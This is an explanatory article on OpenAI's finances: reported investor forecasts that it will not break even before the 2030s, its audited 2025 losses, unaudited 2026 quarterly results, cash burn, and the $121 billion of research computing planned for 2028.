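# OpenAI's reported forecast of no profit before 2030

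## What the April 2026 reports said

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 6 April 2026, the Wall Street Journal published figures from confidential financial documents that OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, had shown to investors before funding rounds earlier in the year. According to the Journal, OpenAI does not expect to break even until the 2030s if the cost of computing power for research is included, and it plans to spend $121 billion on that computing power in 2028. Fast Company then covered the story, and Yahoo Finance republished Fast Company's article on 7 April as *OpenAI doesn’t expect to be profitable until at least 2030* (2026).

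Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has since put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its plans comes from journalists who saw the documents or spoke to people who had.

OpenAI sells access to AI models. Consumers can use ChatGPT for free or subscribe to a fuller version, companies buy it for their staff, and software developers pay to build the models into their own products. OpenAI also sells a coding agent, Codex, and in February 2026 it began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. When it closed its funding round on 31 March, it reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers (OpenAI, *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*, 2026). Business customers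 supplied more than 40% of revenue. By the end of September, OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, and sales were split about equally between consumers and businesses, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

### The terms

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large quantities of data. The investor documents use a wider category, "compute for research", which includes experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. News reports often shorten this to "training costs". Inference is running a finished model to answer a user's request. A company pays for training before it has anything to sell, but it pays for inference on every question, including those from people who pay nothing. A model can therefore bring in more than it costs to run while its maker still loses money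 every year, because developing the next model can cost more than the surplus, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, a summary of documents that leaked in February 2026, puts the company's adjusted gross margin for 2025 at 33%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left for research, salaries and other expenses after the direct cost of delivering the service, which for OpenAI is mostly inference. "Adjusted" means that the company excludes some costs, such as employee pay in shares.

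Three other measures all pass for "losses" in news reports:

- An operating loss is the amount by which running costs, research included, exceed revenue. OpenAI's was about $21 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).
- A net loss is the bottom line of the accounts, which also takes in interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. OpenAI's was $38.53 billion in 2025, a figure that accounting charges from its restructuring inflated, as Clark (2026), in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics*, points out.
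- Cash burn is the cash a company pays out in excess of the cash it receives. The Decoder gives about $8 billion for 2025.

The largest of these figures is nearly five times the smallest, and all three describe the same company in the same year.

Annualized revenue is the current pace of sales projected over a full year, for example one month's sales multiplied by twelve. At a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue already earned. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, although its sales for the whole year came to about $13 billion. The figure also depends on what a company counts as a sale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes much of the apparent gap between the two rivals to sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic books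 as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some of them. In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes doubts that either company's method "would survive a Big Four audit", an audit by one of the four largest accounting firms. OpenAI later gave some grounds for this doubt when it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

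### The forecast

The Journal's article began with the cost of research. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*, a brief that reproduces the opening under the Journal's own title, says OpenAI would spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028 and burn $85 billion in cash that year, even after almost doubling its sales from the year before. The Decoder gives expected revenue of around $62 billion for 2027. Almost doubling that would bring 2028 revenue to a little under $124 billion, so research compute alone would take up nearly all of it, before OpenAI paid for inference or salaries.

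The Journal called the $85 billion "losses" larger than those of virtually any public company in history. The sum is cash burn, and the operating loss for the same year may well be larger. In an earlier forecast, from the summer of 2025, OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a cash burn of $47 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic each showed investors two versions of their profits, one with research compute and one without. Digital Today, a Korean news site that retold the Journal's article at length, reports that OpenAI was on track for a small pretax operating profit in 2026, excluding research compute. With research compute included, OpenAI would not break even until the 2030s.

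The two versions differ widely from the start. The Decoder lists $32 billion for model training in 2026 against expected revenue of $30 billion. If the rest of the business roughly pays for itself, the full operating loss for the year is about equal to the training cost, or around a dollar lost for each dollar of sales. The ratio was worse in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of about $6.7 billion, or roughly $1.50 per dollar of sales, according to 金融界. In the third quarter the loss grew to $10.9 billion, but revenue rose faster, to $10 billion, which brought the ratio down to about $1.09. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

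OpenAI plans to close the gap mainly by increasing sales. Fast Company reported projected revenue of roughly $275 billion in 2030, about twenty-one times the 2025 figure. In February, Ghaffary had reported a projection of more than $280 billion, citing a person familiar with the matter.

Some retellings of the research figures contain an error. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a digest of the Fast Company article, says research spending will rise slightly in 2029 before "dipping below $100 million in 2030". The unit should be billions, since a drop to millions would mean OpenAI nearly closing its research operation within a year. The Decoder's figures confirm this, with total training costs of nearly $440 billion through 2030, including $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Subtracting those two years and the $121 billion for 2028 leaves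 about $220 billion. If slightly more than $121 billion of that falls in 2029, just under $100 billion is left for 2030.

With the unit corrected, the forecast shows that OpenAI expects to approach break-even while still spending close to $100 billion a year on research. The improvement therefore has to come mainly from revenue growing faster than costs, not from giving up research, as the wrong unit implied.

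### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that it puts growth before profit and could cut its spending on training. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had made a similar point in November 2025, when The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI* reported her as saying that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. OpenAI also defended the spending, telling investors in the week of the April article that its early push to add computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

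OpenAI's own figures show a small profit for 2026 if research compute is excluded, so the reply is correct in a narrow sense. But that profit might not last. The newsletter analysis *OpenAI vs Anthropic* objects that the business of selling models can't be separated from research, because a company that stopped its research would soon be selling an outdated model, and competitors would push down its price. How much OpenAI could save by cutting back also depends on how firmly it has committed to buying computing capacity.

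By The Wall Street Journal's account, Friar was less confident on that point inside the company. Its 27 April article, *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026), reported that OpenAI had recently missed its own targets for new users and revenue. According to people familiar with the matter, Friar had told other company leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. A company can believe that it could break even by choice and still worry about paying bills it has already agreed to, but that worry makes the claim less reassuring to investors.

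### What "until at least 2030" means

The Journal's phrase for the break-even date was "until the 2030s", which could mean 2030 or a later year in that decade. Fast Company's headline made the first possible year a minimum, "until at least 2030". Digital Today wrote that OpenAI would break even "only after 2030", which rules out 2030 itself. Both outlets were paraphrasing the Journal's article, so the difference in their wording adds no information about OpenAI's plans.

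Reports that measure cash differ more substantially. The Decoder, drawing on The Information's February 2026 report *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, said OpenAI projected that it would become cash-flow positive in 2030, with a surplus of $39 billion. This is compatible with a later date for profit. Pay in shares counts as a cost in the accounts but uses no cash, and customers who pay in advance provide cash before the company can book it as revenue. Equipment purchases have the opposite effect, because the buyer pays at once but spreads the cost over several years of accounts.

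In the summer 2025 forecast, the operating loss for 2028 exceeded cash burn by $27 billion, or about 27% of that year's expected revenue. If the same dollar gap held in 2030, a cash surplus of $39 billion would correspond to an operating profit of about $12 billion. If the gap instead grew in step with revenue, to 27% of $275 billion, the same surplus would correspond to an operating loss of about $35 billion. These are rough illustrations and don't indicate which outcome OpenAI's documents contain. They show why a positive cash figure for 2030 isn't enough to determine the year in which the company makes a profit.

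The same summer forecast is the source of a firmer date. The Wall Street Journal wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI would burn through roughly fourteen times as much cash as Anthropic before "turning a profit in 2030". Fortune (2025) had cash flow turning positive in 2029 or 2030. There is little evidence that the expected date of profit slipped between November and April, although the reports went from naming a year to naming only a decade. The projected cash surplus for 2030 barely changed between the two forecasts, from $38 billion to $39 billion, while the expected burn for 2029 rose from $8 billion to $51 billion. The Journal may simply have chosen a looser phrase the second time.

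Some pessimistic forecasts for 2030 come from outside OpenAI. In November 2025, the bank HSBC projected that OpenAI would still not be profitable by 2030 and would need at least another $207 billion of computing to keep up with its growth plans (Fortune, 2025). HSBC's estimate rests on its own assumptions about costs and competition.

Judging by its early-2026 figures, OpenAI most likely expected to take in more cash than it paid out for the first time in 2030, and to break even with research compute included no earlier than that year. Its expected cash needs have since grown. The yearly cash figures in the early-2026 forecast add up to a net outflow of $179 billion from 2026 to 2030, while Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, published in September 2026, gives $278 billion for the same five years.

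## What OpenAI has lost so far

OpenAI's past losses are better documented than its plans. In June 2026, Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and critic of the AI industry, published the main figures from the company's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, he had shared the figures with the newspaper, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter.

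An auditor has checked the accounts, but the public knows only what journalists have reported from them. OpenAI declined to comment and had never released audited accounts, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was inclined to reserve judgment on leaked figures, expecting a stock market listing to reveal the final ones. OpenAI has postponed the listing, which delays the release of those figures.

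### Revenue and costs

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The accounts divide the spending into four categories.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
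| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

After the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of delivering the service, OpenAI had 43% of its 2025 revenue left. The adjusted gross margin in the leaked investor documents was lower, at 33%, so some costs must be counted differently there. Research and development is a wider category than research compute because it also includes researchers' pay.

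In 2025, research and development alone cost about $6 billion more than OpenAI's revenue. The other three expense lines add up to $14.8 billion, so OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion even without any research. It therefore had not yet reached the small profit before research compute that it forecast for 2026, although excluding pay in shares might have made up the difference.

Research spending also rose during the year. *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2025) puts research and development costs at $6.7 billion for the first six months. Subtracting that from the audited total for the year leaves about $12.5 billion for the second half, nearly twice as much.

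Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing, charged it $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Of that, $10.59 billion fell under research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. Another $6.05 billion fell under cost of revenue, making up four-fifths of OpenAI's spending in that category. Microsoft also paid OpenAI $303 million, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, another large shareholder, paid it $867 million. If OpenAI booked both sums as revenue, these two shareholders supplied about 9% of its sales.

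Revenue grew 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, while total costs grew 2.7-fold. The operating loss more than doubled in dollars, but it fell from 237% of revenue to 160%.

### From the operating loss to the net loss

Most reports led with the net loss of $38.53 billion. Several adjustments separate it from the operating loss, and most have little to do with running the business.

| Step, 2025 | $ billion |
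|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items (by subtraction) | +2.12 |
| Net loss, all owners | −60.35 |
| Part assigned to "noncontrolling members capital" | +17.87 |
| Part assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | +3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −38.53 |

The $41.55 billion charge comes from the way OpenAI used to raise money. Until it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in late 2025, its investors received convertible interests, which are rights that can turn into equity, instead of ordinary shares. The Financial Times explains that US accounting rules treat such rights as liabilities, which a company has to revalue as its own valuation changes. If an investor paid $1 billion for a right that is now worth $3 billion, the company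 records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can have the same effect. Much of OpenAI's net loss therefore came from a rise in its valuation.

The Financial Times' source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, well below the figure in the accounts. The source may have meant the convertible interests without the warrants, or only the part of the charge that fell on OpenAI's own shareholders. Neither Zitron nor the newspaper explains the difference.

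The charge recurred after the restructuring, although the same source had not expected it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, based on documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders, attributes $12.4 billion of the net loss in the first quarter of 2026 to revaluing investor rights, which still involves no cash. Either some of the old rights survived the restructuring or OpenAI has issued new ones.

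Zitron calls interest and other items minor, but the operating loss and the revaluation charge together come to $62.47 billion, which is $2.12 billion more than the net loss. Interest on OpenAI's savings probably cannot explain the whole difference. The company held $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*. Even if it had invested that much for the whole year at 4%, it would have earned only $1.6 billion.

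The last two steps divide the loss among owners. When a company controls another business without owning all of it, its accounts include that business's whole loss and then separate out the share that belongs to the other owners. Zitron writes that OpenAI "lowered" its net loss by "removing" these costs, and that it is unclear how OpenAI arrived at the amounts. The group's total loss of $60.35 billion still includes them, and $38.53 billion of that total fell on OpenAI's own shareholders. Other owners bore 42% of the net loss in 2024 and 36% in 2025, but the published figures don't show how the split was determined.

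The net loss attributable to OpenAI grew nearly eightfold in a year, from $5.09 billion, while the operating loss grew 2.4-fold. The operating loss is the better guide to how far OpenAI is from breaking even.

### From the operating loss to cash burn

The Financial Times' source also gave a much lower loss for 2025, $8 billion, which excludes the revaluation charge and other non-cash costs, such as pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft. *OpenAI's Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses* describes the $8 billion as cash burn, and the figure matches the cash burn in the investor documents that leaked in February. The operating loss was therefore about $12.9 billion larger than the amount of cash OpenAI used.

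Outsiders can account for only part of that gap:

- **Pay in shares.** OpenAI's was $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, an earlier article in Zitron's newsletter. If the second half was similar, the year's total was about $5 billion.
- **Bills not yet paid.** A company records a cost when it uses a service, which can be months before it pays. At the end of 2025 OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion. Only the increase during the year belongs in the gap, and Zitron doesn't give the opening balance, so $3.7 billion is the most that Microsoft's bills can explain.
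- **Computing credits.** OpenAI records a cost when it uses credits from Microsoft, but it pays no cash. The reports on the accounts don't give the amount.

On these assumptions, the first two items total at most $8.7 billion, which leaves at least $4 billion for the credits and everything else, including bills from other suppliers and money that customers paid in advance. Equipment purchases make that remainder larger. OpenAI's cash flow statement would settle the question, but Zitron did not publish it.

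Paying employees in shares reduces existing shareholders' stakes, while leaving a bill unpaid only moves the cash burn into a later year.

The gap probably explains why OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 were $12 billion higher than planned. In November 2025 Fortune described a plan to spend about $22 billion that year against $13 billion in sales, a shortfall of $9 billion. Revenue matched the plan, and cash burn was close to it. The plan most likely counted cash spending, while the audited total also includes costs that OpenAI paid in shares or credits, or had yet to pay.

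### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's quarterly results for 2026 come from investor documents and briefings and, unlike the 2025 accounts, are unaudited. Reports usually give the loss as an adjusted operating margin, which is the adjusted operating result divided by revenue. A margin of −122% on revenue of $5.7 billion means an adjusted operating loss of 1.22 × $5.7 billion, or about $7 billion.

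| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Pay in shares | 2.3 | 2.2 (by subtraction) | 2.6 |
| Operating loss with pay in shares | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 (by addition) |

When the first-quarter margin came out in May, Zitron objected in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* that nobody had said whether it included training costs, or what it excluded besides stock compensation. Figures from June largely resolve these questions. The Decoder reports a full operating loss of $9.3 billion for the quarter, including just over $2.3 billion in stock compensation. Without that compensation, the loss is about $7 billion, almost exactly the adjusted loss. Stock compensation must therefore be nearly the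 only cost OpenAI excludes, and the adjusted loss includes research compute.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* and Outlook Business cite the Wall Street Journal's report of a $12.3 billion loss in the second quarter, including pay in shares. For the third quarter, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cites the Journal's figure of $2.6 billion for pay in shares, which the adjusted loss excludes. If the adjusted loss again excluded no other significant cost, OpenAI's full operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion.

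Over nine months, OpenAI's operating losses add up to about $35 billion, on revenue of $22.4 billion. The loss is already two-thirds larger than in all of 2025. The loss per dollar of revenue is almost the same, at $1.57 compared with $1.60 in 2025.

OpenAI's loss grew between the second and third quarters even though its margin improved. Revenue rose by 49% and adjusted costs by only 24%, so OpenAI spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue instead of $2.51. But costs were already much larger than revenue, so their smaller percentage increase came to more money. Costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, and the loss grew by the difference.

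The margin improved mainly because sales picked up after OpenAI released new models in July. Dina also cites price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. Slower spending contributed little. Adjusted costs had also risen by about $4.1 billion between the first and second quarters, when revenue rose by only $1 billion and the margin got worse.

The loss will shrink only if revenue grows by more dollars than costs do. A 20% rise in revenue from the third quarter would add $2 billion, so costs could rise by no more than about 10%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn, or $12.5 billion a quarter. If sales stayed at that pace and costs rose by another $4.1 billion, the adjusted loss for the fourth quarter would also be about $12.5 billion. That would be the largest loss yet, even though the margin would improve again, to −100%.

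In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's cash burn was again much smaller than its operating loss. The company burned $3.7 billion, according to *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026), while its net loss was more than $21.3 billion. The burn was well below the pace of the $25 billion that OpenAI had forecast for the year, but The Information warned that cash burn could swing from one quarter to the next.

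### What Microsoft's filings can confirm

Microsoft's published results are a way to check OpenAI's losses without relying on leaks. Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, so it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes Microsoft's explanation of this.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $583 million in January–March 2025, by $1.575 billion in the next quarter, according to Microsoft (2026), and by $3.1 billion in July–September, according to Microsoft's results for that period. This fivefold rise within half a year fits the fast-growing losses in the leaked accounts.

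It is harder to work out OpenAI's loss from these amounts. Windows Central's figure of $11.5 billion for July–September equals $3.1 billion divided by 27%, Microsoft's approximate stake after the restructuring. But the restructuring came after the quarter ended, and Microsoft's stake was larger before it, which would make OpenAI's loss smaller. Net income is also measured after tax, and correcting for that would make the loss larger.

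Zitron found the result hard to believe at the time. A loss of about $12 billion on some $3.3 billion of revenue would mean OpenAI had spent over $15 billion in three months, and he asked in his newsletter where the money had gone. According to the audited accounts, OpenAI's costs for all of 2025 were $34 billion, so it is unlikely to have spent nearly half of that in a single quarter before its spending had peaked. Some of the loss Microsoft recorded was probably a share of the revaluation charge, which was not spending.

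The check stops working after September 2025. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $7.6 billion on OpenAI in October–December, mainly because of the restructuring. It then recorded a loss of only $14 million in January–March 2026 and a gain of $480 million in April–June. A 27% share of OpenAI's operating losses in those two quarters would have been about $2.5 billion and $3.3 billion. OpenAI's sale of new shares to other investors at a high price most likely explains the difference. Such a sale reduces Microsoft's percentage but can raise the book value of its stake, and Microsoft reports that gain and its share of the losses as a single net figure.

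## Research computing and the $121 billion planned for 2028

OpenAI plans to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028, more than six times its total research and development costs for 2025, which included researchers' pay.

### What research compute buys

Before a company trains a model for release, its researchers test ideas on small models that cost little to train. If a change helps, they test it again on larger models, because an improvement at one size can disappear at another. Epoch AI calls the experiments that prepare for the final training run "derisking runs". Some fail, and others produce complete models that the company never releases.

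The final training run has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage requires a lot of inference, since the model must write out each attempt before the grader can score it, and it uses the hardware less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and more slowly in reinforcement learning.

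Companies also run existing models to write new training material, known as synthetic data. Buying data is cheap by comparison. According to *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, OpenAI projects that its spending on data acquisition will fall from $500 million to $200 million.

### How OpenAI divided its computing in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models.

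The totals come from press reports on documents that investors saw in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, so OpenAI recorded only part of the research compute cost in 2024. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which brought research and training together to $5 billion.

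Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025, because a company trains a model some months before it comes out. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying values from the middle of these ranges gives a cost of roughly $390 million.

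For the other models, Epoch started from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10 and 50 trillion trillion operations. A training run of 20 trillion trillion operations at a quarter of the chip's peak speed would need about 22 million chip-hours, which would cost about $45 million at $2 an hour.

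The final runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, but the estimate does not break down that amount by category.

The result depends partly on the two-year assumption. Without any doubling, research compute would be $4 billion, and final runs would make up 12% of it. With a three-year schedule, the figures would be $6 billion and 8%. The documents also contained projections for the last quarter of 2024, but the audited accounts published later are consistent with the total. They show $7.81 billion of research and development spending in 2024, enough to cover $5 billion of computing as well as researchers' pay.

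Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Those runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to 12.2%.

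A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), splits OpenAI's 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and inference, without a finer breakdown. It also describes OpenAI's planned 2026 computing budget, about $50 billion, as roughly triple the 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion, with some $8 billion going to research. The audited accounts point to a higher research share, since research made up nearly two-thirds of what Microsoft charged OpenAI for research and cost of revenue combined.

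If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute in 2028, OpenAI would spend about $12 billion on them and $109 billion on other research computing. One year's ratio is weak evidence for a budget 24 times as large, but it makes it unlikely that the $121 billion is just for training one or two enormous models.

### The planned path and its effect on the forecast

The table combines the research figures in the early-2026 forecast with the cash flow OpenAI expected in the same years. The last column adds research compute spending back to cash flow.

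| $ billion | Research compute | Revenue | Cash flow | Cash flow before research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 30 | −25 | +7 |
| 2027 | about 65 | about 62 | −57 | about +8 |
| 2028 | 121 | just under 124 | −85 | +36 |
| 2029 | slightly over 121 | not reported | −51 | slightly over +70 |
| 2030 | just under 100 | about 275 | +39 | just under +139 |

OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion in cash in 2028, when it planned to spend $121 billion on research computing. Adding that spending back would turn the deficit into a $36 billion surplus. Research computing exceeds the deficit in every year of forecast cash burn, although in 2026 and 2027 the difference is only $7 billion or $8 billion.

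Research compute comes to nearly $440 billion over the whole period. The Information reported a total of $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, so research accounts for about two-thirds, leaving around $225 billion for inference. OpenAI expects to spend about a dollar on research compute for each dollar of revenue until 2028, and about 36 cents in 2030.

The cash surplus in 2030 also depends on research spending falling that year for the first time in the forecast. If OpenAI kept research spending at its 2029 level, it would need at least $21 billion more, and the surplus would shrink from $39 billion to $18 billion or less. If research spending rose by about 15% from its 2029 level, the surplus would disappear. That is much less than the 86% increase OpenAI plans between 2027 and 2028. None of the reports on the forecast explains why research spending would fall.

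The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI pays in cash for all its research compute in the year it uses it. If it paid only $100 billion of the 2028 bill that year and covered the rest later or with computing credits, the surplus before research would be $15 billion instead of $36 billion. The column also isn't a forecast of profit, which is likely to be lower than cash flow. If the gap between them in 2028 were $27 billion, as in the summer 2025 forecast, a $36 billion cash surplus before research would correspond to an operating profit of about $9 billion.

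Results for 2026 cast some doubt on even a small profit before research. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses, which exclude pay in shares, total $28 billion for the first nine months. Adding back $24 billion, three-quarters of the $32 billion planned for research compute, still leaves a loss of $4 billion. Either research has cost more than planned or the rest of the business has lost money. The published results don't separate research from the rest of the business.

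The cash forecast for 2026 has worsened too. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cited people familiar with the company's finances as saying it would burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If research compute is still $32 billion in 2026, the surplus before research becomes a deficit of $13 billion (−45 + 32 = −13). Research compute would have to exceed $45 billion, about 40% more than planned, for there to be a surplus. For 2027, the result improves to a surplus of $25 billion (−40 + 65 = +25), also using the old research figure.

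That old figure may well be too low. OpenAI has raised its research budget before. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) gave $19 billion for training in 2026, compared with $32 billion in the next forecast. Total computing plans have since grown again. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation with about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure through 2030. If two-thirds of that went to research, the five-year research total would be about $570 billion instead of $440 billion. But Stan warns that the July category, which includes infrastructure, may be wider than the earlier one, and the reports give no separate amount for research.

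### Why the cost rises

Part of the increase comes from larger training runs. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected growth to resume with GPT-6, because OpenAI was gaining computing capacity faster than it was enlarging its runs. The cost of experiments tends to rise as well, since a test on a small model gives less information about a run thousands of times larger.

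Frequent releases add to this cost. In the year that Epoch studied, OpenAI released or announced GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, several reasoning models, the video model Sora Turbo and GPT-4.5, along with various updates. Many of these were built on an earlier model, which was much cheaper than starting again, but each still needed its own training and testing. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep releasing models often, as its sales picked up after it released new ones in July 2026.

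Competitors can then catch up for less than the leader paid. Denain and Wu say they can read published research, hear rumors about what worked, train on the output of a leading model, or simply learn that something is possible. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to use for training. A company whose discoveries spread this easily has to keep paying for new ones to stay ahead. The spending data support this explanation only weakly. A follower that can skip experiments should put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax appears to do so, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

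Competition can't easily explain the size of OpenAI's budget, however, because its closest rival plans to spend far less. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter that describes charts from the Wall Street Journal's article, puts Anthropic's training costs for 2028 at roughly $30 billion, about a quarter of OpenAI's $121 billion. The newsletter is not fully reliable on this subject, since its figure for OpenAI's training spending in 2025, $25 billion, is more than the company's entire audited research and development costs. But if the comparison for 2028 is even roughly right, OpenAI plans to spend much of the money in the hope that more research will produce better models, and it could spend less, as far as its supplier contracts allow.

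### What $121 billion would buy

Epoch AI puts the usual price of renting an H100 at about $2 an hour. At that price, $121 billion buys 60.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run about 6.9 million H100s continuously for a year. Epoch's price range is $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same money could run 9.2 million chips at the lowest price or 4.6 million at the highest.

This is about 70 to 170 times as many chips as Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, and OpenAI needed those chips for less than half a year.

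Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s for research and inference at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together the five developers had 6.1 million for all purposes, less than OpenAI would need for research alone in 2028. OpenAI's research computing in 2028 would also equal about a third of the world's total AI computing power in 2026, which *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, another Epoch article, puts at 20 million H100s.

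OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. At the same power per unit of computing, 6.9 million H100s would draw about 7.5 gigawatts, enough for about 6 million homes. Across the price range, the draw would be between 5 and 10 gigawatts.

An estimate based on OpenAI's own spending is similar. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, an average of perhaps 1.25, on a computing budget of about $17 billion. That is about $13.6 billion per gigawatt for a full year. At that rate, $121 billion would pay for about 9 gigawatts. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, so using 9 for research in 2028 would fit within its plans.

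These conversions use the prices and chips of 2024 and 2025. By 2028 OpenAI will rent newer chips that do more work per dollar, so its budget will probably buy more computing than 6.9 million H100s would provide. The newer chips should also do more work per watt, which makes the electricity figure harder to predict.

### Why research costs do not follow the number of users

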